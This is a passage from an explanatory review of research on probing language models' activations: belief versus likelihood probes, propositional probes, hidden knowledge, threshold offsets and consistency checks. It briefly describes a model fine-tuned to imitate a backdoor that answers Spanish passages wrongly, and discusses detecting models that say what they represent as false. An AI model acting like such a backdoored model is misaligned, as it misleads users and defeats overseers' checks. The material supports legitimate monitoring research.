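Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. A model can give the same answer in many ways. Asked for 2 + 2, it might write "4", "four" or "that makes 4". Yu and colleagues call all the continuations that give one answer its *answer basin*, and they call the total probability of those continuations the basin's mass. They hypothesize that probes that seem to detect correctness actually track this mass, which is how strongly the model favours an answer.

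One study trained separate probes on two sets of questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The model strongly favoured the correct answer in the first set and a wrong answer in the second, but the labels were accurate in both. The study compared the probes with a simple baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log probability. On the same new questions, probes trained on the first set beat the baseline and probes trained on the second did worse than it, in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets.

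Yu and colleagues also trained probes without any correct answers, teaching them only to rank wrong answers by how strongly the model favoured them. On science questions with Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. Interventions on Gemma-3-4B also followed the model's preference. A direction built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when it was wrong.

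This is strong evidence that such probes don't detect correctness itself, but much weaker evidence that they don't detect belief. If a model favours a wrong answer because it believes it, a belief probe *should* agree with the model rather than the label. Training only on such questions would teach a probe to give high scores to whatever the model disbelieves, so we would expect the reversed results. The believed answer and the favoured answer differ only when something other than belief determines the model's answer, and these experiments gave the models no particular reason to answer against their own judgement.

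Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before the text mentions a possible answer may be detecting the upcoming mention rather than a decision. It recommends training a second probe at the same position to predict the next answer mentioned, then checking that the signal for the final answer remains after accounting for that prediction.

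A probe's reading can be ambiguous. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truthfulness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first reply in a conversation, then applied the same probe, unchanged, after the user spoke again. The readings moved with whichever answer the model kept. This could mean that the model's belief had changed or that the probe had been tracking the answer all along.

### Experiments that would separate them

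Researchers can separate truth from likelihood by testing probes on statements where the two conflict. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) ran a similar test for grammar, using sentences whose probabilities pointed towards the wrong label. The probes' accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, so they were evidently detecting more than probability. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes did well on negated statements about cities, even though the false ones tend to be more probable than the true ones.

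Coherence with the surrounding text is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, especially on falsehoods that sounded plausible to people in an earlier era. However, the direction separating those falsehoods from others was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probes don't seem to be responding to that kind of plausibility.

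To tell whether a probe detects what a model believes or the answer it is about to give, we need to test the model when it has a reason to say something it takes to be false. For example, we can give it the statement "Paris is in Spain" and tell it to label the statement correctly in one case and incorrectly in another. We can then read the probe in both cases, and also push the activations towards "true" to see whether the answer shifts towards "true" or "false".

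| If the direction tracks | Reading when told to answer wrongly | Effect of the push when told to answer correctly | Effect of the push when told to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| belief | false | towards TRUE | towards FALSE |
| the coming answer | true | towards TRUE | towards TRUE |

The last column is the most informative. If the model now treats Paris as being in Spain and is still answering wrongly on purpose, it should output FALSE. A direction that only makes the word TRUE more likely can't produce that reversal. The push has to come early enough, probably while the model is still processing the statement, because by the time it reaches "Answer:" it may already have turned its judgement into a reply.

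## Do language models report the situation they are tracking?

Researchers can't ask Othello-GPT who owns a square on the board it tracks, but they can ask a chatbot about a text it has read. After reading "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", a chatbot can say where Alice lives, and researchers can compare its answer with what its activations contain about her. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) provided some of the early evidence that language models track the situations a text describes. Linear probes on two older models, BART and T5, could recover the current properties of things in a text, and editing those representations changed what the models wrote in predictable ways.

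### Tying names to properties

If one probe finds Alice and Bob in a passage and another finds Laos and Peru, we still don't know who lives where. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) solved this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* with probes that output whole statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

Each passage describes two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so there are six facts to recover besides the names. The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The method starts with ordinary linear probes, one for each kind of word. The country probe has a direction for each of 16 countries. At every token, it outputs the country whose direction best matches the activations, or nothing if no match is strong enough.

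The next step uses *binding*. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) had proposed that a model gives the same abstract tag to a name and to the properties that belong with it. The activations over "Alice" would then encode both the word itself and a tag it shares with "Laos". If the tag were a single number, it might be +2 for Alice and Laos and −2 for Bob and Peru. Multiplying the tag for Laos by Alice's gives 4, and by Bob's gives −4, so the probe assigns Laos to Alice.

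In Tulu, about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tag. To find them, the researchers gave both people the same tag, which erases the link between name and country, and then looked for pairs of changes to a name and a country that together restored correct answers. When they swapped this part of the activations between two of the names in passages about three people, the model's answers swapped those two people's countries. Swapping random parts of the activations never did this without also swapping the names.

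In the simplest passages, a rule that pairs each property with the nearest earlier name would be correct every time, without access to the model. But in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", that rule would put Laura in Peru, while the tags correctly grouped Peru with Greg. The method is partly sensitive to the order of names and properties, however, and with three people the tags did not clearly separate the second from the third.

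### When the answers go wrong

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on template sentences, but also tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model direct questions about each passage. They repeated the test with "Always answer the opposite." in front of the passage. The table shows how often all six facts were correct.

| Passages | Model's answers | Probe | Answers after "opposite" | Probe after "opposite" |
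|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probe. The probe uses the passage's tokens, which come before any question, so it can't simply be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Under normal conditions, though, the model's answers were more accurate than the probe in every row.

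The Jaccard index is a more lenient measure than requiring all six facts to be right. It divides the number of facts that appear in both the probe's list and the true list by the number of distinct facts in the two lists combined. A list of six facts with one wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71. The probe's Jaccard score was 0.90 on the short stories and 0.78 on the Spanish ones.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, imitating a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The copy's answers had a Jaccard index of 0.00, while the probe's was 0.68. But the probe now recovered all six facts in only 9% of passages, so the training either changed the internal representation or made it harder for the probe to read.

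A model that gives a wrong answer because it was told to say the opposite isn't deceiving anyone. But these two tests do show that a model's activations can still represent a passage accurately when its answers are wrong.

The internal representation isn't always accurate, however. In another test, the passages gave the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate when the passage went against the stereotype, although the effect on the probe was much smaller. Feng and colleagues suggest that bias affects the model twice, first when it links a gender to the job and again when it answers. If the first step goes wrong, the answer and the internal representation can agree and both be false.

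### A complete picture or scattered notes?

The propositional probe collects names and properties from separate tokens and joins them itself, so its success doesn't show that the model ever forms a complete representation of the scene.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the whole situation, using passages about seven boxes. Each passage lists the boxes' contents, describes some changes ("Put the watch into Box 1") and ends with "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes trained to locate every object across all seven boxes were less than 30% accurate on objects the passage mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probing at the full stop before "Box 1 contains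 the" did no better.

The model doesn't seem to keep a running inventory. It apparently leaves the facts where the text mentioned them and gathers the relevant ones once the text indicates which box matters. This causes errors that an inventory would avoid. For example, the model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" by tagging the jar as something not to output, and the tag applies to every box. Othello-GPT does represent its whole board, perhaps because it has to predict a legal move after every token and any square might matter.

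Models use several signals, not just one shared tag, to track which facts belong together. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" by finding the position of the clause about pie and fetching the name there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that in lists of 20 such clauses, position explained the models' choices at either end but only about 20% of them in the middle. There, the models relied more on links between particular words and on direct pointers to the answer. A probe that reads only one of these signals could fail on a long list that the model handles well.

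Real texts also often give one person several properties of the same kind. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied this in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), using passages in which, for example, Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the tag had one part for the person and another for the relation, so "Austin" and "Berlin" shared the first part but not the second. Disturbing the activations along the directions that encode the tag made the answers much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

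### A wrong number in the working

A model solving a problem in steps also has to keep track of its earlier work. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested what happens when that work contains an error. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and put the answers to earlier steps into the conversation. In the corrupted versions, one of these answers was wrong. For instance, if the first step was to find the price of four boxes at $5 each, the conversation might give $9, the result of adding instead of multiplying. Other errors included answers that were one too high, ten times too big or in the wrong unit. Any later steps already in the conversation carried on from the wrong number.

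The researchers tested four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In every case, a linear probe distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of error also detected the fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91.

But the probe was no better than guessing (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting when the corruption would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores. Without extended reasoning, none of the models expressed any doubt in any of their 258 outputs each. For one model, the researchers added an instruction to recheck whenever the probe detected an error, but this didn't change whether any of 65 final answers was right.

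Goel and colleagues describe this as "knowing but not saying", which may overstate what the models know. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a probe on one model's embeddings, before the first layer, already had an AUROC of about 0.91, so much of the signal may just be which numbers and units appear in the text. They also asked the models how confident they were, not whether an earlier step was wrong. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers for the corruption to spoil and makes the failure predictions uncertain. The safer conclusion is that a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect an error that a probe can easily detect.

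### Walking into walls

A model's actions in an environment are also evidence of what it takes to be true. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a maze drawn in text on a 9-by-9 grid, with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and moved up, down, left or right. The researchers collected 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions.

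The researchers used probes on the model's activations to estimate the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, both just before and just after the model reasoned. Separately, they showed the model the same grids and asked it direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

A model can make a bad move because it misjudges the situation, prefers the wrong outcome, or fails to act on its estimate or preference. To separate these causes, Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each situation. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value the agent loses by making its actual move instead of the best single move for the situation the probes decoded. For example, suppose the probes put the agent in cell A with 80% probability and cell B with 20%. The gap is the expected value of the best single move under those probabilities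 minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

| | Move up | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| Value if in cell A (80%) | 10 | 0 |
| Value if in cell B (20%) | 0 | 10 |
| Expected value | 8 | 2 |

If the agent moves left, the gap is 8 − 2 = 6. If it moves up, the gap is zero even if it is really in cell B, because up was the better choice given the estimate.

When the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning, the gap averaged 0.467. After reasoning, it averaged 0.268. But the decoded position became less precise. On situations outside their training data, the probes found the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. They came within one step of it 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

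Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers calculated the gap. If the probes in the example were split evenly between the two cells, both moves would have an expected value of 5, and the gap would be zero whatever the agent did. A vaguer estimate can therefore shrink the gap by itself. The total expected loss, which also includes the loss from not knowing the position, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The inferred values are also rough. The researchers fitted them separately before and after reasoning, and the values predicted just 29.2% and 45.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random. The end of the reasoning may also be a poor place to look for the agent's position, since the model can still access the grid through attention.

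In three cases, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the direction it had chosen, the model correctly answered that it was blocked.

### Asking again starts a new run

The model answered the question about the wall in a separate run, and the question drew attention to that particular cell. The answer therefore doesn't show that the model knew about the wall in the original run and ignored it. The original decision may never have used this information. In the experiment with the boxes, the contents of Box 1 became readable only once the question had named Box 1, and asking about a wall might have a similar effect.

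Okcu and colleagues make this point themselves and exclude the model's answers from the belief-action gap. They also compared the two kinds of reading on 15 positions. The direct answers about neighbouring walls were all correct, while probes on the original activations were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction. The question may have brought out information that the decision had lacked, or the probes may have missed information that was there, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

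Probe results from saved text also need careful interpretation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) obtained activations by feeding finished reasoning back through models. It warns that probing these activations shows what can be decoded from the completed text, which isn't necessarily what was active when the model wrote it.

Intervening while the model is deciding gives more direct evidence of what the decision depends on. In the maze study, the researchers paused the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the preferred move in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Editing the activations by adding a direction associated with another move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random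 direction. Other edits to the activations might work better, but the written reasoning clearly influenced the move, which an answer from a separate run could not have done.

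## If the probe is right and the answer is wrong, what has failed?

Probes are often more accurate than the answers of the models they read, which could mean that the models know more than they say. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this idea with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions with two possible answers each. The probes were always more accurate, but by very different amounts. With GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 61.8% for the model's answers, on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches (BoolQ), 88.6% compared with 84.1% on science exam questions (SciQ), and 71.0% compared with 50.4% on true and false claims (CREAK).

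### Sorting the disagreements

These averages don't show what happened on any single question. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the model and the probe gave to the right answer. In their illustration, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. (Sting is a singer whose band was called The Police.) Counting only these two answers, the model gives the right one a probability of 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22, while the probe gives it 0.9.

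If we call a probability below one third confidently wrong and one above two thirds confidently right, there are nine possible combinations.

| | Answer confidently wrong | Answer uncertain | Answer confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | model confabulation | agreement | heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | agreement | probe confabulation | probe error |

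The Sting example belongs in the top left corner. Liu and colleagues put *deception* in quotation marks because the label requires only a confident contradiction, not an intention to mislead. In *model confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. If the probe had given "no" a probability of 0.55, its answer would still count as right in an accuracy score, although it would be close to a guess. *Heterogeneity* means that the model and the probe do well on different questions, so one is confidently right where the other is unsure.

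Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. The model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. Combining the two predictions raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, higher than either alone, so the model's answers contained information that the probe had missed.

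The probes' main advantage was better *calibration*, which means that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, attributed this to the probe having trained on many labelled examples of the task, while the model had seen none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. A probe can therefore outperform a model's answers simply because it has had more training on the task. The model may still have had hidden knowledge, since the extra training may have taught it to report what it already represented.

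### Facts that a model can rank but not produce

A more demanding approach is to compare the probe with the best scoring method based on the model's output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and counts how often a method scores the correct answer higher. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some method based on its internal computations does better, by a statistically significant margin, than every method based on its output probabilities.

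The experiment used three output scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. Here are the scores from Gemma-2-9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

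| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

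The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But all the scores are below 0.5, so the usual cutoff would reject all six answers.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output score in all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to going from 50% of pairs to 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. The best output score was always the probability of "True", so these models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

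Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 7.2% of the questions, none of the samples was correct and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong answer. The probe can't have just been favouring likely answers on these questions. If anything, its training would have encouraged that, because the correct examples were always the model's own first choices.

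The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the three tested are a small sample. The probe had also been trained on labelled answers, while the output scores had no training, the imbalance Casper described.

Several of the same researchers later looked for this kind of knowledge without examining the model's internals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in Wikipedia. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The test somewhat understates recall, because a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but answer all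 four questions about it to count as knowing it. Still, these results suggest that a better prompt would elicit some knowledge that seems to be available only through a probe.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token made accuracy worse. The cue gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error might be a good guess. But the models also continued a correct first token more confidently than a wrong one of the same type that had been equally probable, which suggests that they recognised the correct one. The cue fixed about two thirds of errors when the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third when it had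 ranked below the top thousand. In many of these cases, then, the model had been close to choosing the right answer.

### A model that always answers YES

A badly placed cutoff can also make a model appear to have hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid. The other 600 each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so half its answers were correct.

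A linear probe on layer 18, tested only on logical structures missing from its training data, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The logit margin between YES and NO, which needed no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information had therefore reached the output scores, and was lost only when the program turned those scores into a word.

Five invented margins show how this can happen.

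| Conclusion | In fact | Logit margin | Answer with cutoff at 0 | Answer with cutoff at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid | 5 | YES | YES |
| B | valid | 4 | YES | YES |
| C | invalid | 3 | YES | NO |
| D | valid | 2 | YES | NO |
| E | invalid | 1 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and all five margins are, so it answers YES every time and gets only three right. Moving the cutoff to 3.5 makes four answers right without changing the ranking.

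The *threshold offset* measures how far the margins are from the cutoff. It is the average margin divided by the margins' standard deviation. In the example, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the offset is about 2.1. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cutoff of about 2.93 on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

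Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly the same. The examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins relative to the cutoff, much less by improving the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than a new cutoff could achieve, so the reasoning probably did more than shift the margins.

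To test how general this was, the researchers varied the question's wording, the two answer words and their order in five models from three families. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Beyond an offset of about 2, models did no better than guessing, even when their margins ranked the conclusions well.

The repair has practical limits. A cutoff fitted to one wording worked less well on another, and accuracy was 63% to 75% when the two wordings' offsets differed by about 2. Placing the cutoff at the median margin worked as well as fitting it, but only because the researchers knew that half the conclusions were valid. Someone checking a chatbot's claims wouldn't usually know what share of them is true.

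### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations:

- **Miscalibrated:** the margin has a high AUROC. The output scores contain the verdict, and a new cutoff can recover it.
- **Concealed:** the probe has a high AUROC but the margin is near 0.5. The verdict is in the activations but doesn't reach the output scores, so recovering it requires access to the activations.
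- **Absent:** both are low. No linear probe finds a verdict at any layer, so there is nothing for this method to recover.

The margin is a kind of linear probe on the final layer, with weights fixed by the model's training. A trained probe can use a better direction or an earlier layer, so the difference between their AUROCs roughly measures how much is concealed.

| Model and task | Answers | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
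|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | all YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, short mazes | all YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, long mazes | all YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the logic task, the smallest model showed mostly miscalibration and a little concealment. The larger models showed almost no concealment. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers allowed it only those two words, it got 94.3% right.

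Some of the signal in the logic task may have little to do with logic. A probe on activations from the conclusion without the premises still reached an AUROC of 0.817, perhaps because negated conclusions often sound odd. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion swapped the roles of things in the valid one, where removing them reduced the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592.

The mazes remove this problem. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Each wrong position is the right answer to another maze, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

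On paths of four to six moves, both the margin and the probe were close to chance. This is expected if the model can't follow such paths without writing anything down, and it shows that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. On paths of two or three moves, the probe found a modest signal, 0.204 above chance, and the margin contained less than half of it (0.087). For logic, the margin contained more than four fifths of the probe's signal. The margin may therefore reflect less of what the probe finds when a model has only partly worked out the answer, though this result comes from one small model on one task.

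One failure doesn't fit any of the three categories. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no cutoff can fix. The model had apparently mixed up the letters.

### When the wording gives the answer away

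Most claims of hidden knowledge concern answers that a model writes itself, but a probe that predicts whether those answers are correct may be detecting flaws that are visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions, and used probes to predict which ones were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier based on ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under the stricter of two standards for a correct answer. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could often spot a wrong answer without checking the logic.

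A probe can also score well on a popular test set by picking up differences in wording between correct and false answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 ways of detecting false or unsupported answers on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of those four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording scored 0.98 without using the model. A similar score from a probe on HaluEval is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden knowledge.

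Two kinds of trained probe did well on HaluBench, however, scoring about 0.91 where the wording comparison was no better than guessing. One was the probe Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Methods that needed no labels did little better than chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. That dataset tests whether a reply sticks to the documents supplied with the question, not whether the reply is true, so a truth probe could reasonably fail on it.

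A probe that reads the activations before the model starts its answer can't rely on the answer's wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared such probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its topic and any year it mentioned. On a new set of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations improved predictions of whether its answer would be correct by about 3 percentage points or less. On two established sets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 21 to 25 points, which was several times Qwen's gain on one set and about twice its gain on the other. How much a probe adds evidently depends on the model. Visible clues can't explain Llama's gain, and most of its signal transferred between question sets.

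### How much hidden knowledge is left?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence supports this for one kind of logic problem, in models of up to 8 billion parameters that had no reason to mislead, but not for the whole literature. Still, anyone claiming hidden knowledge should now show that the probe beats the margin with a well-placed cutoff.

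This makes some of the earlier results look weaker. GPT-J's answers on CREAK, the one dataset with many cases of "deception", were 50.4% correct, which is what we would expect if nearly all of them were the same. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template and thought a better one would probably change the pattern. The results Burns and colleagues reported for CCS are less affected, because they had already adjusted the cutoff for the models' answers, and CCS still scored four points higher.

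A badly placed cutoff can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because the gap measures how well each score ranks the answers to a question, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's own verdict on each answer among the output scores, and the probe still did better. The probe's advantage in training remains a concern.

Multiple-choice questions are a harder case. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, the first probe was 80.1% accurate, while Qwen2.5-7B's own answers were 58.8% accurate. On most tests of factual knowledge, the probe and the model were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers then edited the activations in the middle layers so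 that the signal for the model's choice matched the signal for the correct option. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. They edited the activations along directions quite different from those that directly raise the scores of the option labels, so the disagreement between the probe and the answer seems to arise before the output.

Even so, something like a threshold offset may be part of the problem. Park and colleagues also used BBQ, a social bias test where "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A model that avoids an answer regardless of the evidence has a kind of offset, but one tied to the answer's meaning rather than to a particular word or letter. A probe trained on the same test can learn how often "undetermined" is right. On TruthfulQA,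 Hussain and Kantarcioglu's wording comparison scored 0.69, so the probe may have learned partly from the style of the correct options. Fitting an offset for each type of answer to the model's own option scores would show how much of the gap requires access to the activations.

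## What can be learned by checking a model's answers against each other?

Companies rarely share the activations of their best models, but anyone who can question a model can check its answers against each other. Suppose its answers include the claims that Paris is in Spain, that Paris is on the Seine, and that the Seine flows only through France. We can tell that at least one of these claims is false without looking any of them up.

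Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using this on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup, for example, should have given it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however good or bad either forecast was. The most common checks are:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.
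- **Implication:** a claim is no more probable than anything that follows from it.
- **Conjunction:** "A and B" is no more probable than A alone or B alone.
- **Paraphrase:** rewording a claim doesn't change its probability.

### Betting against a model

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a candidate winning an election and 0.5 to that candidate not winning. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate doesn't. A bettor can then sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays $1 and keeps 20 cents whoever wins. If the two probabilities added to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

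The size of this profit is a crude measure of inconsistency. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01. But the second pair implies both an 11% and a 1% chance that the claim is false, which is a much bigger disagreement than 50% against 60%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market, where a trader earns money by moving them. A trader who moves a claim's price from *p* to *q* earns ln *q* − ln *p* dollars if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) dollars if it is false.

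Against 0.7 and 0.5, the trader's best plan is to move the claim to about 0.60 and its negation to about 0.40, which earns about 4 cents either way. In general, if the model gives *a* to a claim and *b* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The profit is 1 cent for answers of 0.5 and 0.6, and nearly 6 cents for 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failed check.

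### Chess engines and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues first tried their method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of several rotated or mirrored versions of each, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the positions. Even a novice could see that at least one evaluation was wrong in each of these cases, though perhaps nobody could tell which one.

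Two language models then answered 380 forecasting questions, each in several versions. The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question about banana exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
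| Order over time | The men's 100-metre record can't get slower between 2025 and 2040 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations. The Bayes' rule figures look worse partly because of the scoring. The researchers took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted, while the probabilities of a claim and its negation had to add up to more than 0.2 above or below 1.

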